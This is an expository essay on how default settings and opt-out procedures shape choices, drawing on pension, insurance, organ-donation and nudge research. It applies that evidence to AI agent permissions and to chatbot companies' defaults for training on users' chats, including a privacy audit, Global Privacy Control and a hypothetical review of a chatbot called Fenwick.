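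Defaults can also hold people when a lot of money is involved. Chandrashekar and colleagues recount a natural experiment in car insurance. Drivers in New Jersey started with a cheap policy that limited their right to sue after an accident, and could pay more for the full right. Pennsylvania drivers started with the full right and could give it up for a lower premium. About 20% of drivers in New Jersey bought the full right, and 75% in Pennsylvania kept it. If drivers in the two states had similar preferences, at least 55% would have kept whichever option their state started them with.

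In the classic study of pensions, the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) looked at a large American company that began to enrol new employees automatically in its 401(k), a workplace retirement account, unless they opted out. Among comparable recent hires, 49% of those who had to sign up took part, compared with 86% of those the company enrolled.

Those figures describe the first months or so of a job. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, followed the money for longer at nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from first-year behaviour, as early studies invited people to do, suggests that the defaults raised saving by 2.6% of income. The full accounting gave 0.6%, for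 four reasons:

- Employees without automatic enrolment raised their contributions over time and closed much of the gap.
- Many employees declined the automatic increases.
- Many left before they had earned the right to keep all of their employer's contributions.
- People who left a job cashed out 42% of the money in their accounts.

Employees accepted automatic contribution increases less often than an earlier study had suggested. That study put acceptance at about 85%, but its data mostly did not show whether contributions rose on the scheduled date. Across 21 firms, Choi and colleagues found that 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Acceptance was around 60% at plans run by the investment company Vanguard, and Choi and colleagues suggest that the employees they studied may have noticed each increase more. If so, a default may hold people less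 strongly when it repeatedly draws their attention.

Any figure for stickiness should state when it was measured. With pensions, people can undo much of the default's early effect by making different choices later. But a late opt-out from training data doesn't affect models already trained, so most of the harm comes from early stickiness.

### Recorded consent and actual transplants

Organ donation also shows that a default can change recorded consent much more than it changes outcomes. Johnson and Goldstein compared European countries and found that effective consent was 12% in opt-in Germany and 99.98% in opt-out Austria. But the Austrian figure counts everybody who had not objected, including people who had never heard of the rule. After adjusting for differences between countries, such as religion and hospital infrastructure, they found that opt-out was associated with 16.4 actual donors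 per million people, compared with 14.1 under opt-in. That is a useful increase of about 16%, but it is far smaller than the difference in consent rates.

Later researchers disagree about how much of even this increase the default causes. In *Does changing defaults save lives?*, Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020) review experiments and comparisons between countries and over time. They conclude that consent, donation and transplantation are all higher under opt-out, though the default is one factor among many. In *Opt In?*, Chan, Gupta and Xu use newer data on countries that changed their laws. They conclude that opt-out laws raised donation only where the authorities enforced them strictly and limited the family's power to refuse, and that weak opt-out laws had negligible or even negative effects.

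The family's role helps to explain this. Relatives who know that someone signed up have evidence of what the person wanted, whereas relatives of someone who never objected have very little. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite New England figures from 2010 to 2012 in which the organ recovery rate was 32 to 44 percentage points higher when the potential donor had registered. People who register may already have more willing families, so registration may not have caused the whole difference. Still, an opt-out rule can increase recorded consents while making each one less informative to whoever has to act on it.

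### Pooled estimates and the missing studies

A 2019 meta-analysis by the psychologist Jon Jachimowicz and three colleagues combined the results of 58 experiments on defaults, with 73,675 participants in total. According to a summary by Columbia Business School, defaults shifted decisions by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations on average. If people would otherwise split evenly between two options, a shift of this size means that roughly 63% pick an option when it is preselected and 37% pick it when the other option is preselected.

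Results varied widely around this average. White and colleagues point out that the heterogeneity in this meta-analysis was 98%, meaning that nearly all the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Several studies found no effect or a negative one. Defaults worked better in consumer decisions than in environmental ones.

The average may also be too high, because researchers and journals tend to publish experiments that worked and leave out those that didn't, a problem called publication bias. This problem became the centre of a dispute after Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled studies of "nudges", which include reminders and labels as well as defaults. They reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, according to the research-methods blog Data Colada. They had themselves calculated that the figure would fall to between 0.08 and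 0.31 if they adjusted for moderate or severe publication bias.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same studies by averaging over several statistical models of publication bias, and estimated an average effect of 0.04. A separate reanalysis by Szászi and colleagues gave −0.01, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). Maier and colleagues concluded that "no evidence remains that nudges are effective as tools for behavior change". But they also found that effects varied within almost every type of nudge, so some nudges could work even if the average one did not, as quoted in PsyPost's *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging*.

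Newer estimates have not settled the matter. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes an analysis that pools 14 earlier meta-analyses, covering more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million participants. It found a small positive effect that became statistically indistinguishable from zero after correction for publication bias. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that the method Maier and colleagues used can pull a real effect towards zero twice, first by starting from an assumption that favours small effects and then by averaging in a model where the effect is exactly zero. Data Colada objects to averaging such different studies at all, arguing that the result has no meaning.

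The dispute matters less for somebody setting a default than its headlines suggest, because it concerns nudges in general, and the failure of a reminder is little evidence about the effect of a preselected box. The 0.68 estimate for defaults is probably too high, given how much the organ donation effect shrank in a larger sample. But the insurance and pension results come from the records of whole states and companies, so a small, lucky sample cannot explain them. Defaults can clearly be powerful, but nobody can tell from a pooled average how likely people are to keep a particular default privacy setting.

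### Slippery defaults

In most of these experiments, nobody stood to gain from changing the participants' minds, but companies often gain when customers leave a default. The legal scholar Lauren Willis argues in *When Nudges Fail* (2013) that a default meant to protect people is unlikely to work when firms have both the motive and the means to move them out of it. She calls such defaults "slippery". Firms can move customers more easily when they have access to them, when the decision is confusing, and when customers are unsure what they want.

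Her main example is the bank overdraft. Since 2010 a federal rule has barred American banks from charging a fee for covering a cash withdrawal or one-off debit card payment that overdraws an account, unless the customer has opted in. If the customer does nothing, the bank may either decline the transaction or cover it without a fee. In theory this default protects customers strongly, because opting in normally takes effort.

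The effort of switching normally keeps people in a default, but banks made it more burdensome to stay than to leave, as Willis explains in *When Nudges Fail* (2013), a post for the blog Credit Slips. For example, if a bank asks again at every login and stops only when the customer agrees, staying takes dozens of refusals while leaving takes one "yes".

Willis adds that a firm can aim its persuasion at the people who are worse off outside the default. A bank earns the most in overdraft fees from customers who overdraw often, so it has the most reason to persuade the customers the rule was meant to protect. The cost model seems too favorable to opt-in because it assumes the same loss for every refuser, whereas a company that gains most from the most sensitive chats might persuade the refusers who lose most.

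Privacy is a promising field for this kind of persuasion. Willis observes in a later article, *Why Not Privacy by Default?*, that most consumers oppose tracking but want many of the benefits it can provide. A company can appeal to whichever of these attitudes suits it. People may even leave a good default without persuasion. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021) show in *Rethinking Nudge* that when it is hard to find out which option is better, some people opt out uninformed, so the difficulty can make a default slippery instead of sticky.

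When this happens, the formula for stickiness can give a negative value. If 40% of users agree to training under a forced choice but 55% turn it on under an opt-in default with a persuasive prompt, *s* is 1 − 55/40, or about −0.38. Stickiness can't really be negative, so this result means that at least 15% of users left a default they would have chosen for themselves. A value just above zero doesn't rule this out, because willing users who stayed with the default may offset unwilling users who left it.

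Apple limits how app developers can persuade users to accept tracking. Since 2021, developers who want to track iPhone users across other companies' apps and websites have had to show a prompt with the choices "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow". Apple designs the buttons, and developers supply only a short explanation. They can show their own screen first to argue for tracking, but they cannot keep showing the prompt until the user gives in. Banks, by contrast, wrote their own overdraft appeals and decided how often to repeat them.

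Consent rates for Apple's tracking prompt are easy to misread, because users can also refuse all tracking requests in advance in the phone's settings. Suppose 30 users in 100 have turned requests off, and 28 of the other 70 tap "Allow". The consent rate is then 40% among people who saw the prompt but 28% among all users. The 28% figure measures how many users accept tracking, and the 40% figure is the one to use when comparing two versions of the developer's explanation.

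### Running the test on an AI product

A chatbot company can measure how strongly a default holds people by randomly assigning new accounts to opt-in, opt-out or forced choice. All three groups see the same sentence about training, and the company records each account's setting after perhaps 30 days and again after 180. It should not train on any of these chats during the test, because users in the opt-out group have not been asked and the results may show that most of them object.

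The groups do not have to be huge. With 1,000 users in each, the estimate of 0.85 from the opening example would have a margin of error of about 0.03. With 39 in each, as in the second privacy experiment, the margin would be about 0.15, because the estimate would depend on just three or four people who opted out.

Bad wording does more harm than a small sample. If the opt-in group reads "Help improve our models" and the opt-out group reads "Do not use my chats", the company can't separate the effect of the default from the effect of the wording, which was the problem with comparing 48.2% and 96.3%. It should also test the forced choice with the answers in a different order and with the sentence phrased the opposite way, using a few hundred users for each version. If refusals vary as much as they did for Chandrashekar and colleagues, the users have not understood the question, and it isn't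 worth calculating *s* until they do.

Some people in the forced-choice group will close the page instead of answering, and objectors may be the most likely to do so. If 600 of 1,000 users object and 100 of those objectors quit, the company sees 500 refusals among 900 answers, or 56% instead of 60%. It should report how many people quit in each group. A general opinion survey about AI training cannot replace this group, because its respondents may not use the product and their answers have no consequences.

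White and colleagues found that time pressure strengthens defaults, so a test on people rushing through sign-up may overstate how strongly the same setting would hold them when they have more time. Existing customers are also poor test subjects, because they have lived with the old default and some have already switched away from it. If the company emails the opt-out group about the setting halfway through the test, it measures the combined effect of the default and the email.

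Some people leave a default without objecting to it, because they press the wrong switch or turn off every setting they find. The company can check for this by asking a random sample of the opt-out group, at the end, what they want. If one percentage point of the 9% were happy for their chats to be used in training, only 8 in every 60 objectors switched, and stickiness rises from 0.85 to 0.87. The same follow-up can ask whether people discuss health or clients' business in their chats, since stickiness among those users may matter more than the overall figure.

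For an agent, the company can compare users whose agent may delete files by default, users whose agent must ask first, and users who choose a rule during installation. Checking the setting only once is less useful here, because people who choose a rule before the agent has done anything are guessing, and people whose agent must ask have a new reason to change the rule each time it interrupts them. The company should therefore ask all three groups which rule they want after a few weeks of real tasks, and compare each person's answer with the rule they have.

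## Setting the terms for leaving the default

Suppose a test finds that 85% of the users who object to training on their data never turn it off. The company could change the default, or keep it and make the opt-out setting easier to find. Ayres argues that the altering rule, which sets how people can leave a default, deserves as much thought as the default itself, because the freedom to opt out is of little use to people who can't work out how.

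One of Ayres's examples is *Jacob & Youngs v Kent*, a New York case of 1921 about a building contract that called for one brand of pipe. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the owner's duty to pay did not depend on the brand. He said owners could make it depend on such details "by apt and certain words", but he did not supply the words. Ayres wants courts to include a sentence that would have worked, so that the next owner can copy it. Summer Yue had a similar problem when she told her agent to confirm before acting, because the instruction did not change any setting. Agent software could respond to such an instruction by naming the setting that enforces it or offering to turn that setting on.

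### Cheap exits and costly mistakes

Ayres starts from the view that leaving should be cheap. A few standard words should be enough, and a court should also accept other words that make the same intention clear. But some people leave a default by mistake. A harder exit prevents some of these mistakes, at the price of more effort for everyone who leaves, and it puts off some people who would be better off leaving. In simplified notation, Ayres adds up the costs like this:

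total cost = *c·L* + *E*₁·*M*₁ + *E*₂·*M*₂

*L* is the number of people who leave the default and *c* is what leaving costs each of them. *M*₁ people leave by mistake and lose *E*₁ each, while *M*₂ people stay by mistake and lose *E*₂ each.

Suppose 1,000 people use an agent that asks before it deletes a file. Letting it delete without asking would be an improvement for 300 of them but not for the other 700. The company can let people change the rule with one click, or add a confirmation page. Those who keep the default by mistake lose 5 each in needless interruptions.

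| | One click | Confirmation page |
|---|---|---|
| People who leave | 330 | 260 |
| People who leave by mistake | 50 | 10 |
| People who stay by mistake | 20 | 50 |
| Cost of leaving, per person | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Total cost if leaving by mistake costs 20 | 1,133 | 580 |
| Total cost if leaving by mistake costs 2 | 233 | 400 |

The confirmation page is worth having if the loss from a mistake exceeds about 6.2. A user whose agent deletes files permanently might well lose that much, but one whose agent moves them to the trash probably won't. Microsoft's design guidelines, which Ayres uses throughout, therefore recommend an "undo" instead of a confirmation where possible. Windows itself did not follow this advice. It asked people to confirm moving a file to the Recycle Bin, which they could reverse, but not saving over an old version, which they couldn't.

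### Making people notice

A confirmation prevents mistakes only if people read it. Ayres points out that a borrower who has to initial a mortgage in fifty places will rush through all fifty, and computer users learn to press "delete" and "yes" as one movement. He proposes several devices that are harder to get through without thinking.

The simplest way to make people think before leaving a default is to label the button with a reason to stop. Microsoft's guidelines recommend "Uninstall anyway" over "Uninstall", because people who have just asked to uninstall a program will press the plain word without thinking. An agent could likewise replace "Allow" with "Delete 214 files without a backup". Another option is a delay. The US Army's travel-planning site times how long soldiers keep the page of risks open, and sends them back if they click too soon. A company could do the same on the page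 that lets an agent spend money, although people can wait out the delay without reading the page.

The law can also require specific words. In American sales law, a seller who disclaims the basic promise that goods are fit for ordinary use must generally mention "merchantability" or use another recognised phrase, such as "as is". A similar rule for chatbots might recognise consent to training only if the screen displayed "train our models on your chats", not "improve our services". An old French ordinance went further and made marine insurers write certain unusual clauses by hand. Similarly, a user who wants an agent to run any command could have to type "may delete files without asking".

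The company can also test people before letting them leave the default. American researchers who want access to health records must first take an online course and answer 14 of 15 questions correctly. Before letting an agent send email unprompted, a user might have to answer "Will you see each message before it goes out?" But a company that wants people to pass will write an easy test. Ayres found that students could pass the federal test on student loans by choosing "true" or "all of the above" every time. Tests also shut out people who read poorly, and Ayres compares them with the literacy tests that some states once gave voters. They are probably best kept for rare and dangerous permissions.

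A "password" altering rule requires words that nobody would use by chance. Ayres compares it with the flight simulator hidden in Excel 97, which opened only after a particular series of keystrokes. An agent could be designed to drop all its safety checks only when the user enters a phrase printed at the end of the page on the risks. This would prevent users from turning off the checks by accident, but they could still copy the phrase from a forum without reading the page.

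Finally, the rule can give people time to change their minds. American buyers have three days to cancel many doorstep sales, though Ayres notes that people rarely use such rights. A cooling-off period may be more useful for training than for doorstep sales, because a company can't easily remove a chat from a finished model. The company could keep new chats out of training for two weeks after a user opts in.

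Ayres would back these devices with "altering penalties" for parties that get someone out of a default by a method the law disfavours. For example, if a company hid its request for consent behind a "Continue" button, a regulator could make the company treat everyone who pressed it as having refused.

### An audit of 38 companies

Companies often make leaving a default harder for reasons unrelated to preventing mistakes. In May 2026, two researchers at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group in Washington, published *Good Luck Opting Out* (Kraczon and Sherman, 2026), an audit of how companies let people opt out of the sale and sharing of their data. The audit covered 15 data brokers, four social media companies, nine other large technology companies, six surveillance vendors and four dating apps. The researchers chose the companies by hand for variety in size, business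 and type of data, and favoured companies whose data could expose people to stalking or violence. Google and Meta each appear twice, once as social media companies and once for their AI models.

Each researcher worked alone in a private browser window, looked for the opt-out page, and went through the process with a list of 24 criteria, stopping just before submitting the request. They then compared notes and described eight manipulative patterns.

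| Pattern | Companies | AI developers named |
|---|---|---|
| No clear way to opt out of sale and sharing | 6 with a form that lacks the option, plus some with no instructions | OpenAI, Meta |
| No clear link from the homepage or privacy policy | At least 15 (homepage) and 17 (policy) | Anthropic, Google (Gemini), Meta (Llama), Mistral; OpenAI for the homepage only |
| Several separate forms | At least 15 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (Gemini), Meta, Mistral |
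| Deceptive statements about what opting out achieves | At least 14 | OpenAI |
| Confusing or misleading language | Over 20 | OpenAI |
| Login or paid subscription before opting out | At least 11 | OpenAI, Google (Gemini), Meta (Llama), Mistral |
| Design that hides important information | "Many" | OpenAI, Meta |
| Preselected boxes | 4 | None |

OpenAI did worst among the AI developers. Its form let people ask for the removal of personal information from ChatGPT's answers, but had no option covering sale or sharing. OpenAI also did not plainly explain that it might already have scraped a person's data for training and would not remove it from its systems. Kraczon and Sherman call that omission deceptive, which is a broad use of the word. Anthropic had no form, but it told people to change their privacy settings, reject cookies and turn on a browser signal. It was the only one of the five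 that the audit did not list as requiring a login.

The audit did not cover training switches, so its results provide little evidence about them. A company can do badly on data sales and still have an easy training switch, and Claude's takes only a few menu steps to reach. The audit also did not check whether each company sells data. A missing opt-out is a serious failing if the company does, but may not matter otherwise.

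The audit also had no users in it, so it doesn't show how many people look for an opt-out, give up, or press the wrong button. Kraczon told Bloomberg Law's *Uber, Meta Make it Hard for Users to Stop Data Sales* (2026) that "two researchers looking really hard" couldn't find some opt-outs. If so, ordinary customers are unlikely to find them. Nor does the audit show whether smaller obstacles, such as an extra form, stop one person in a hundred or half of them. Kraczon and Sherman do cite an experiment by Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz in which mildly manipulative screens more than doubled sign-ups for a dubious service. To measure the effect of its own opt-out, a company would have to randomly assign users to two versions of it. The researchers also never submitted an opt-out request, so they don't know which companies would have honored one.

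### One signal for every site

Even a well-designed opt-out is tiresome if people have to find it on hundreds of websites. Global Privacy Control (GPC) lets them opt out once, in the browser. Under the specification, *Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (Zimmeck, Snyder and colleagues, 2025), the browser adds the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to every request it sends to a website. The value 1 means that the person doesn't want the site to sell or share their data, or to use it for advertising based on their activity across different sites. Websites must ignore any other value, so people can't use the signal to give consent. A website can also publish a small file declaring that it supports GPC, and more than 385,000 had done so by August 2026, according to *WG New Spec* (2026), a review by W3C, the body that sets web standards.

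Global Privacy Control's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists Brave and DuckDuckGo as browsers that send the signal unless the user turns it off, while Firefox users have to turn it on. Colorado forbids a general-purpose browser that comes with a device from sending the signal by default, but allows products marketed as privacy tools to do so. The reasoning seems to be that choosing such a product is itself a choice about privacy.

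Kraczon and Sherman count twelve American states that require companies to honour universal signals. *Global Privacy Control (GPC) Legal and Implementation Considerations Guide*, by Zucker-Scharff, Brookman and Zimmeck, explains that California and Colorado have both declared GPC legally binding. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million after California accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things. Since January 2026 businesses in California have also had to let people confirm that an opt-out took effect, for example by displaying "Opt-Out Request Honored", according to Traverse Legal's *CCPA 2026 Regulations*. National Law Review (2025) reports that browser makers will have to include a setting for such a signal from January 2027. On 4 December 2026 California's privacy agency, CalPrivacy (2026), opened a public consultation on further rules. Under the California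 Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), the signal overrides a conflicting setting on one company's site that allows sale, though the company may point out the conflict.

Amazon received about 349.5 million requests to opt out of cross-site advertising in 2025, most of them from visits with Global Privacy Control (GPC) already on. One person can account for many visits, so this isn't a count of people, but Amazon would have received few of those requests if each had required a form.

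GPC does not reach the training that most concerns chatbot users. Zucker-Scharff and colleagues explain that it isn't meant to limit what a company does with data from its own users on its own service, so OpenAI or Anthropic could receive the signal and still train on a user's chats. If a forum sold its members' posts to an AI developer, the signal might well apply, since that is a sale to a third party, but much would depend on how each state defines "sale" and whether it exempts public posts. A developer that scrapes the forum never receives the signal, because browsers send it only to the sites their users visit. (Publishers have separate machine-readable ways to reserve rights in their works.)

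European data protection law might provide another route. It lets people object when a company relies on its "legitimate interest" to use their data, and some commentators think GPC could express that objection, but Zucker-Scharff and colleagues knew of no European regulator that had said so. No one can simply add a value meaning "do not train" to GPC, because Zimmeck and colleagues deliberately left out any way to extend the signal. They had seen earlier websites check for one exact value and fail when anything followed it. A training signal would need its own new line and a law requiring companies to obey it.

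### Which direction should be hard?

People can leave a good default on impulse. Someone in a hurry may let an agent delete files just to dismiss a prompt, and regret it later. Companies can also steer people out of a default, as American banks did when they pushed customers to opt in to overdraft protection, and this is easier when leaving takes little effort. Sometimes the harm falls on other people, for instance when an agent sends careless emails to strangers.

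Ayres uses a numerical example to argue that when leaving a default harms others, making it deliberately awkward to leave can be better than either making it effortless or banning it. His numbers can be applied to 100 users who all want their agents to send email without asking. Eighty of them would gain 5 each and twenty would gain 100 each, but each agent would do 20 worth of harm to the people it writes to. If leaving the default takes no effort, everyone leaves, and the net gain is 2,000 + 400 − 2,000 = 400. A ban yields no gain. If leaving takes 5.01 worth of effort, only the twenty who gain most will leave, and the net gain is 2,000 − 400 − 100.20 = 1,499.80.

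Making a default harder to leave works only if the effort deters the right people. Ayres concedes that over-optimistic buyers may be the least deterred, because they overrate what they will get. A procedure that is hard to understand can also favour the sophisticated party that the rule was meant to restrain. A company with a persuasive prompt can get its customers to complete almost any number of steps.

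Granting an agent permission should take some thought, but withdrawing it should take almost none. A user who lets an agent delete files may lose them for good, whereas a user who withdraws that permission only gets more questions. The same goes for training on chats, because consent is hard to undo once the company has trained a model, while a user who refuses can still agree later. Some laws already lean this way. Alabama's 2026 privacy law requires companies to make withdrawing consent at least as easy as giving it. In California, a company must wait at least 12 months after an opt-out before asking the person to allow sale or sharing again, so it can't ask at every login.

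A company could reply that refusing also affects other users, because training on one person's chats may improve the product for them. Ayres mentions a benign version of this argument, a window with the question "Are you sure you don't want to report this problem to Microsoft?" One such question seems fair, since it gives people a reason and takes a second to answer. The argument doesn't justify a long menu path, which burdens people without telling them anything, and the company is a poor judge of how much its product needs their data. Some settings, however, carry risks either way. For example, an agent that must ask before installing updates could leave a computer open to attack. For these settings, a short explanation of each option is better than making either one hard to choose.

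### A test for a reviewer

A hypothetical chatbot called Fenwick has a data page with one switch, labeled "Improve Fenwick for everyone", above the words "Your conversations may help us build better services". When the switch is on, the company trains on the user's chats. Pressing "Continue" at sign-up turns the switch on.

A reviewer starts by counting the steps in each direction. Turning the switch off takes seven steps, in which the user opens the menu, then Settings, then Account, then Data, flips the switch, dismisses a warning and enters a password. The user can turn it back on in one step from a banner above every new chat. Turning it on is the risky choice here, so it should take more steps than turning it off. The reviewer should also note anything hard to read, since one unclear switch may stop more people than two extra screens. Kraczon and Sherman found an unclear switch in the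 dating app Bumble, where the colours could make people wrongly think they had opted out.

Next the reviewer checks that the control works as labeled. According to Fenwick's privacy policy, the company still trains on any chat the user has rated, even with the switch off. Turning the switch off also erases the user's chat history, which punishes people for leaving, and the page doesn't mention this. An outsider can do little more than compare the label with the policy and watch what changes in the app. Someone inside the company can type distinctive sentences into test accounts with the switch off, then search the next set of training data for them.

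To see whether the choice lasts, the reviewer turns the switch off, signs out, signs in on another device, updates the app, moves to a paid plan and looks again after 30 days. Fenwick fails on the second device, because the app stored the choice on the phone and not in the account. California has a rule against a similar failure with browser signals. According to Traverse Legal, a business that knows who a person is may not treat the later absence of the signal as consent. The banner counts against Fenwick as well, since one careless tap undoes the choice. (If the company itself changes the default later, it needs to give separate notice.)

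Lastly, the reviewer checks whether people know what they chose. The day after sign-up, she asks 200 people who turned the switch off and 200 who left it on, "May Fenwick train on what you type today?" Suppose 170 of those who turned it off answer correctly, but only 70 of those who left it on do. Guessing would produce about 100 correct answers in each group. Most people who turned the switch off understood it, but most who left it on either think their chats aren't used for training or don't know.

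The company could rename the switch "Train our models on my chats", make it cover rated chats, and store the choice in the account. It could also move the switch to the first Settings page, remove the warning, the password, the banner and the link to chat history, and add a short explanation that appears only when someone turns training on. Turning training off would then take three steps (the menu, Settings and the switch), and turning it on would take four. If the people who left it on still gave only 70 right answers out of 200, the "Continue" button would probably be the cause, and the company would have to ask users openly about training at sign-up.

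## Setting the default for training on users' data

Fenwick is hypothetical, but most large chatbot companies start their users in the same position. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues compared the policies of six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed the links, and opened an account with each chatbot to see what a new user sees. They coded the resulting 28 documents by hand, mostly using categories from California's privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's coding.

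King and colleagues concluded that all six companies appear to train on chats by default, including Anthropic since its 2025 policy change. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention training. They included it because of a notice inside its Nova chatbot, and their summary table lists its default as "Not Specified". They also contradict themselves about Google, writing that it has no clear opt-out but listing one in the table. In a footnote, they mix up the two terms, writing that Anthropic moved from opt-out to opt-in when it moved from opt-in to opt-out.

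A privacy policy shows what a company allows itself to do. A company that "may" train on chats could use all of them, a small sample or none, and an outsider reading the policy can't tell which.

### Where the defaults stand now

The table gives the defaults for personal accounts in the companies' more recent documents.

| Service | If the user does nothing | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI may train on chats | A setting, a privacy portal, or a temporary chat |
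| Claude | New users choose at sign-up; Anthropic may train unless the setting is off | A setting, or an incognito chat |
| Gemini | Google trains on chats of users aged 18 or over | Turning off "Keep Activity", or a temporary chat |
| Copilot | Microsoft trains on chats of signed-in adults in most countries | A setting for text and another for voice |
| Meta AI | Meta trains on chats and public posts | An objection form in the EU, none in the United States |
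| Amazon Nova | Amazon keeps chats to improve its services, including AI models | None specified |

Gemini users who opt out of training lose other features. According to the August 2026 version of the questions and answers that accompany Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, a user who turns off Keep Activity also stops new chats from appearing in her history and loses some connected apps, including Google Workspace. She therefore can't refuse training and still keep a record of her ordinary chats, whereas Microsoft has separate controls for training and history. If a Gemini user with the setting off sends feedback on an answer, Google may also use the last 24 hours of her chats, much as Anthropic may use a whole conversation after a thumbs-up.

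Google's default depends on what a person shares. Keep Activity is on by default for adults, according to a Google help page that uses the setting's older name. But Google doesn't use audio recordings, live video or shared screens to improve its services unless the user turns on another setting. When someone talks to Gemini aloud, the default is therefore opt-out for the transcript and opt-in for the recording.

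Microsoft never trains on the contents of files that people upload to Copilot. It also doesn't train on data from users under 18 or from anyone in Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea or Vietnam. When Microsoft announced the training in *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use*, it exempted the European Economic Area "until further notice", but its current list of excluded places doesn't include that area. Microsoft promised in the announcement to "always ask first", but it described a notice followed by at least 15 days in which users could opt out before training began. Microsoft says in its FAQ that opting out excludes past, present and future conversations, but on its privacy controls page it promises to exclude only future ones.

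Meta says it trains its AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts and on people's interactions with its AI features. In November 2025, the fact-checking site PolitiFact found that people who post publicly or use the chatbot cannot opt out. It also noted that Meta may use information about people who have no account if it appears in someone else's public post.

It is still unclear whether Amazon trains its models on users' Nova chats. The *Amazon Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores AI developers on disclosure, records Amazon's answer that it keeps the chats to develop and improve its services, "including artificial intelligence models". The centre gave that answer no credit, partly because improving a model does not necessarily mean training it. In its *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, Amazon says directly that it trains its models on interactions with Alexa,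 its voice assistant, though users can restrict how it uses their voice recordings.

Some settings also control more than their labels suggest. King and colleagues report that Anthropic keeps chats for 30 days if the user refuses training and for five years otherwise. Someone who leaves training on because she wants to help may not realise that she has also agreed to the longer storage period.

### Why business customers start at "no"

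The same companies usually leave training off for organisations. OpenAI does so for its business, education and healthcare versions of ChatGPT and for its API, which programmers use to send requests to its models. Microsoft excludes anyone who signs in to Copilot with an organisation's account, and Amazon doesn't train on prompts that customers send to Nova through its cloud service, Bedrock. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system, in which paying customers have privacy by default while the public has to opt out of training.

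Payment doesn't fully explain the division. Anthropic applies its consumer rules to people who pay for its Pro and Max plans, while Microsoft exempts individuals who use Copilot inside a Microsoft 365 Personal or Family subscription.

Bargaining power may explain more. A bank that wants 10,000 accounts will have a lawyer read the contract, and it can take its money to a competitor. If nearly all such customers would insist on switching training off, having it off by default saves everyone the trouble of changing it. The default is then majoritarian and reflects the choice of people who know what is at stake.

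Another explanation is that business data carry different risks and duties. A hospital owes confidentiality to its patients and a law firm to its clients, and neither can waive that duty for them by leaving a default setting unchanged. Microsoft gives a similar reason, citing commercial customers' "varying compliance requirements".

Neither explanation fits perfectly. A lone programmer who uses OpenAI's API has almost no bargaining power but gets the same default as a bank, though this may only mean that one rule for every API customer is simpler to run. The explanation based on duties doesn't fit well either, because companies set defaults by type of account, not by content. A solicitor who pastes a client's contract into her personal ChatGPT account gets the consumer default, although she owes the client the same confidentiality as at work. If she asks for a recipe using her office's version,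 OpenAI excludes it from training, although it involves no client information.

Both explanations are probably partly right, but they have different implications for consumers. If businesses refuse because they understand training, many consumers might also refuse if they understood it as well as businesses do. If businesses refuse because of duties to other people, their choice has little relevance to a consumer planning a holiday, but more to one asking about a friend's illness.

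The business default also shows how a company behaves when customers must opt in to sharing their data. OpenAI tells API customers that it would use shared data to find patterns of use, measure the quality of its models, and guide future testing and training. It lets an organisation share data from one project and not another. Ayres and Gertner would predict roughly this behaviour when the better-informed party dislikes the default, since the company has to explain why people should share and offer terms they might accept. An individual ChatGPT user can keep a single conversation out of training by making it temporary, but otherwise one setting covers all her chats.

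### The argument for opt-out

Companies that favour opt-out argue that everyone benefits from a better model. OpenAI says that shared content makes its models more accurate, safer and better at solving users' own problems. A person who refuses still gets the improved model, so each user has a reason to let others contribute the data. If enough people reason this way, or never get round to opting in, everyone gets a worse product.

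The companies' other main argument is that data from volunteers alone would underrepresent some users. Microsoft wants its models to learn colloquial phrases and local references from Copilot conversations, and it argues that more varied conversations help it serve regional languages and cultures. Amazon calls data from a diverse range of customers "necessary" for Alexa to recognize speech in different accents and dialects and in noisy rooms. Volunteers might be mostly enthusiasts who write standard English and ask about software, and a model trained on their chats could serve other people less well.

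Supporters of training by default can also argue that few people object strongly, since most chats are about ordinary things, and that anyone who does mind can opt out. Asking everyone for permission would then interrupt many indifferent users to protect the few who object and could change the setting themselves.

The argument about diversity is more persuasive than one about the amount of data. King and colleagues put ChatGPT's users at 700 million in August 2025. If only 7% of them opted in, OpenAI would still have chats from 49 million people. But those people might differ from other users, and collecting more chats from the same kind of person wouldn't correct that.

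Opt-out doesn't guarantee a balanced sample either. People who know about the setting and care about privacy are the most likely to opt out, and Microsoft excludes teenagers and all users in Brazil, Nigeria and Vietnam. A company could also fill gaps directly, for example by paying speakers of an underrepresented dialect to contribute conversations. That costs money, whereas data from users who never change the setting is free, so a company may prefer opt-out even if the alternatives would work.

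The claim about few objectors needs evidence from people who were asked, which a low opt-out rate can't supply.

### The argument for opt-in

King and colleagues want lawmakers to require opt-in for training on chats, partly because users may not know about the training. Few people read privacy policies, and reading just one would often not be enough. The researchers had to consult six documents for OpenAI, and for nearly every company they found practices disclosed in a secondary document but not in the main policy. They also object to OpenAI's label for its training switch, "Improve the model for everyone", because it makes refusal feel selfish. The label describes the benefit OpenAI claims but omits the risk.

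Chats can also be unusually revealing. A search for "HIV treatment" suggests an interest in the subject. In a conversation, a person may explain that he has HIV and how he caught it, which is King and colleagues' own example. Removing his name may not be enough if he also mentions his job and his town. Of the six companies, only Microsoft described removing particular kinds of personal information from chats before training. (Others may do so without having described it in those documents. OpenAI now reports that it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data.)

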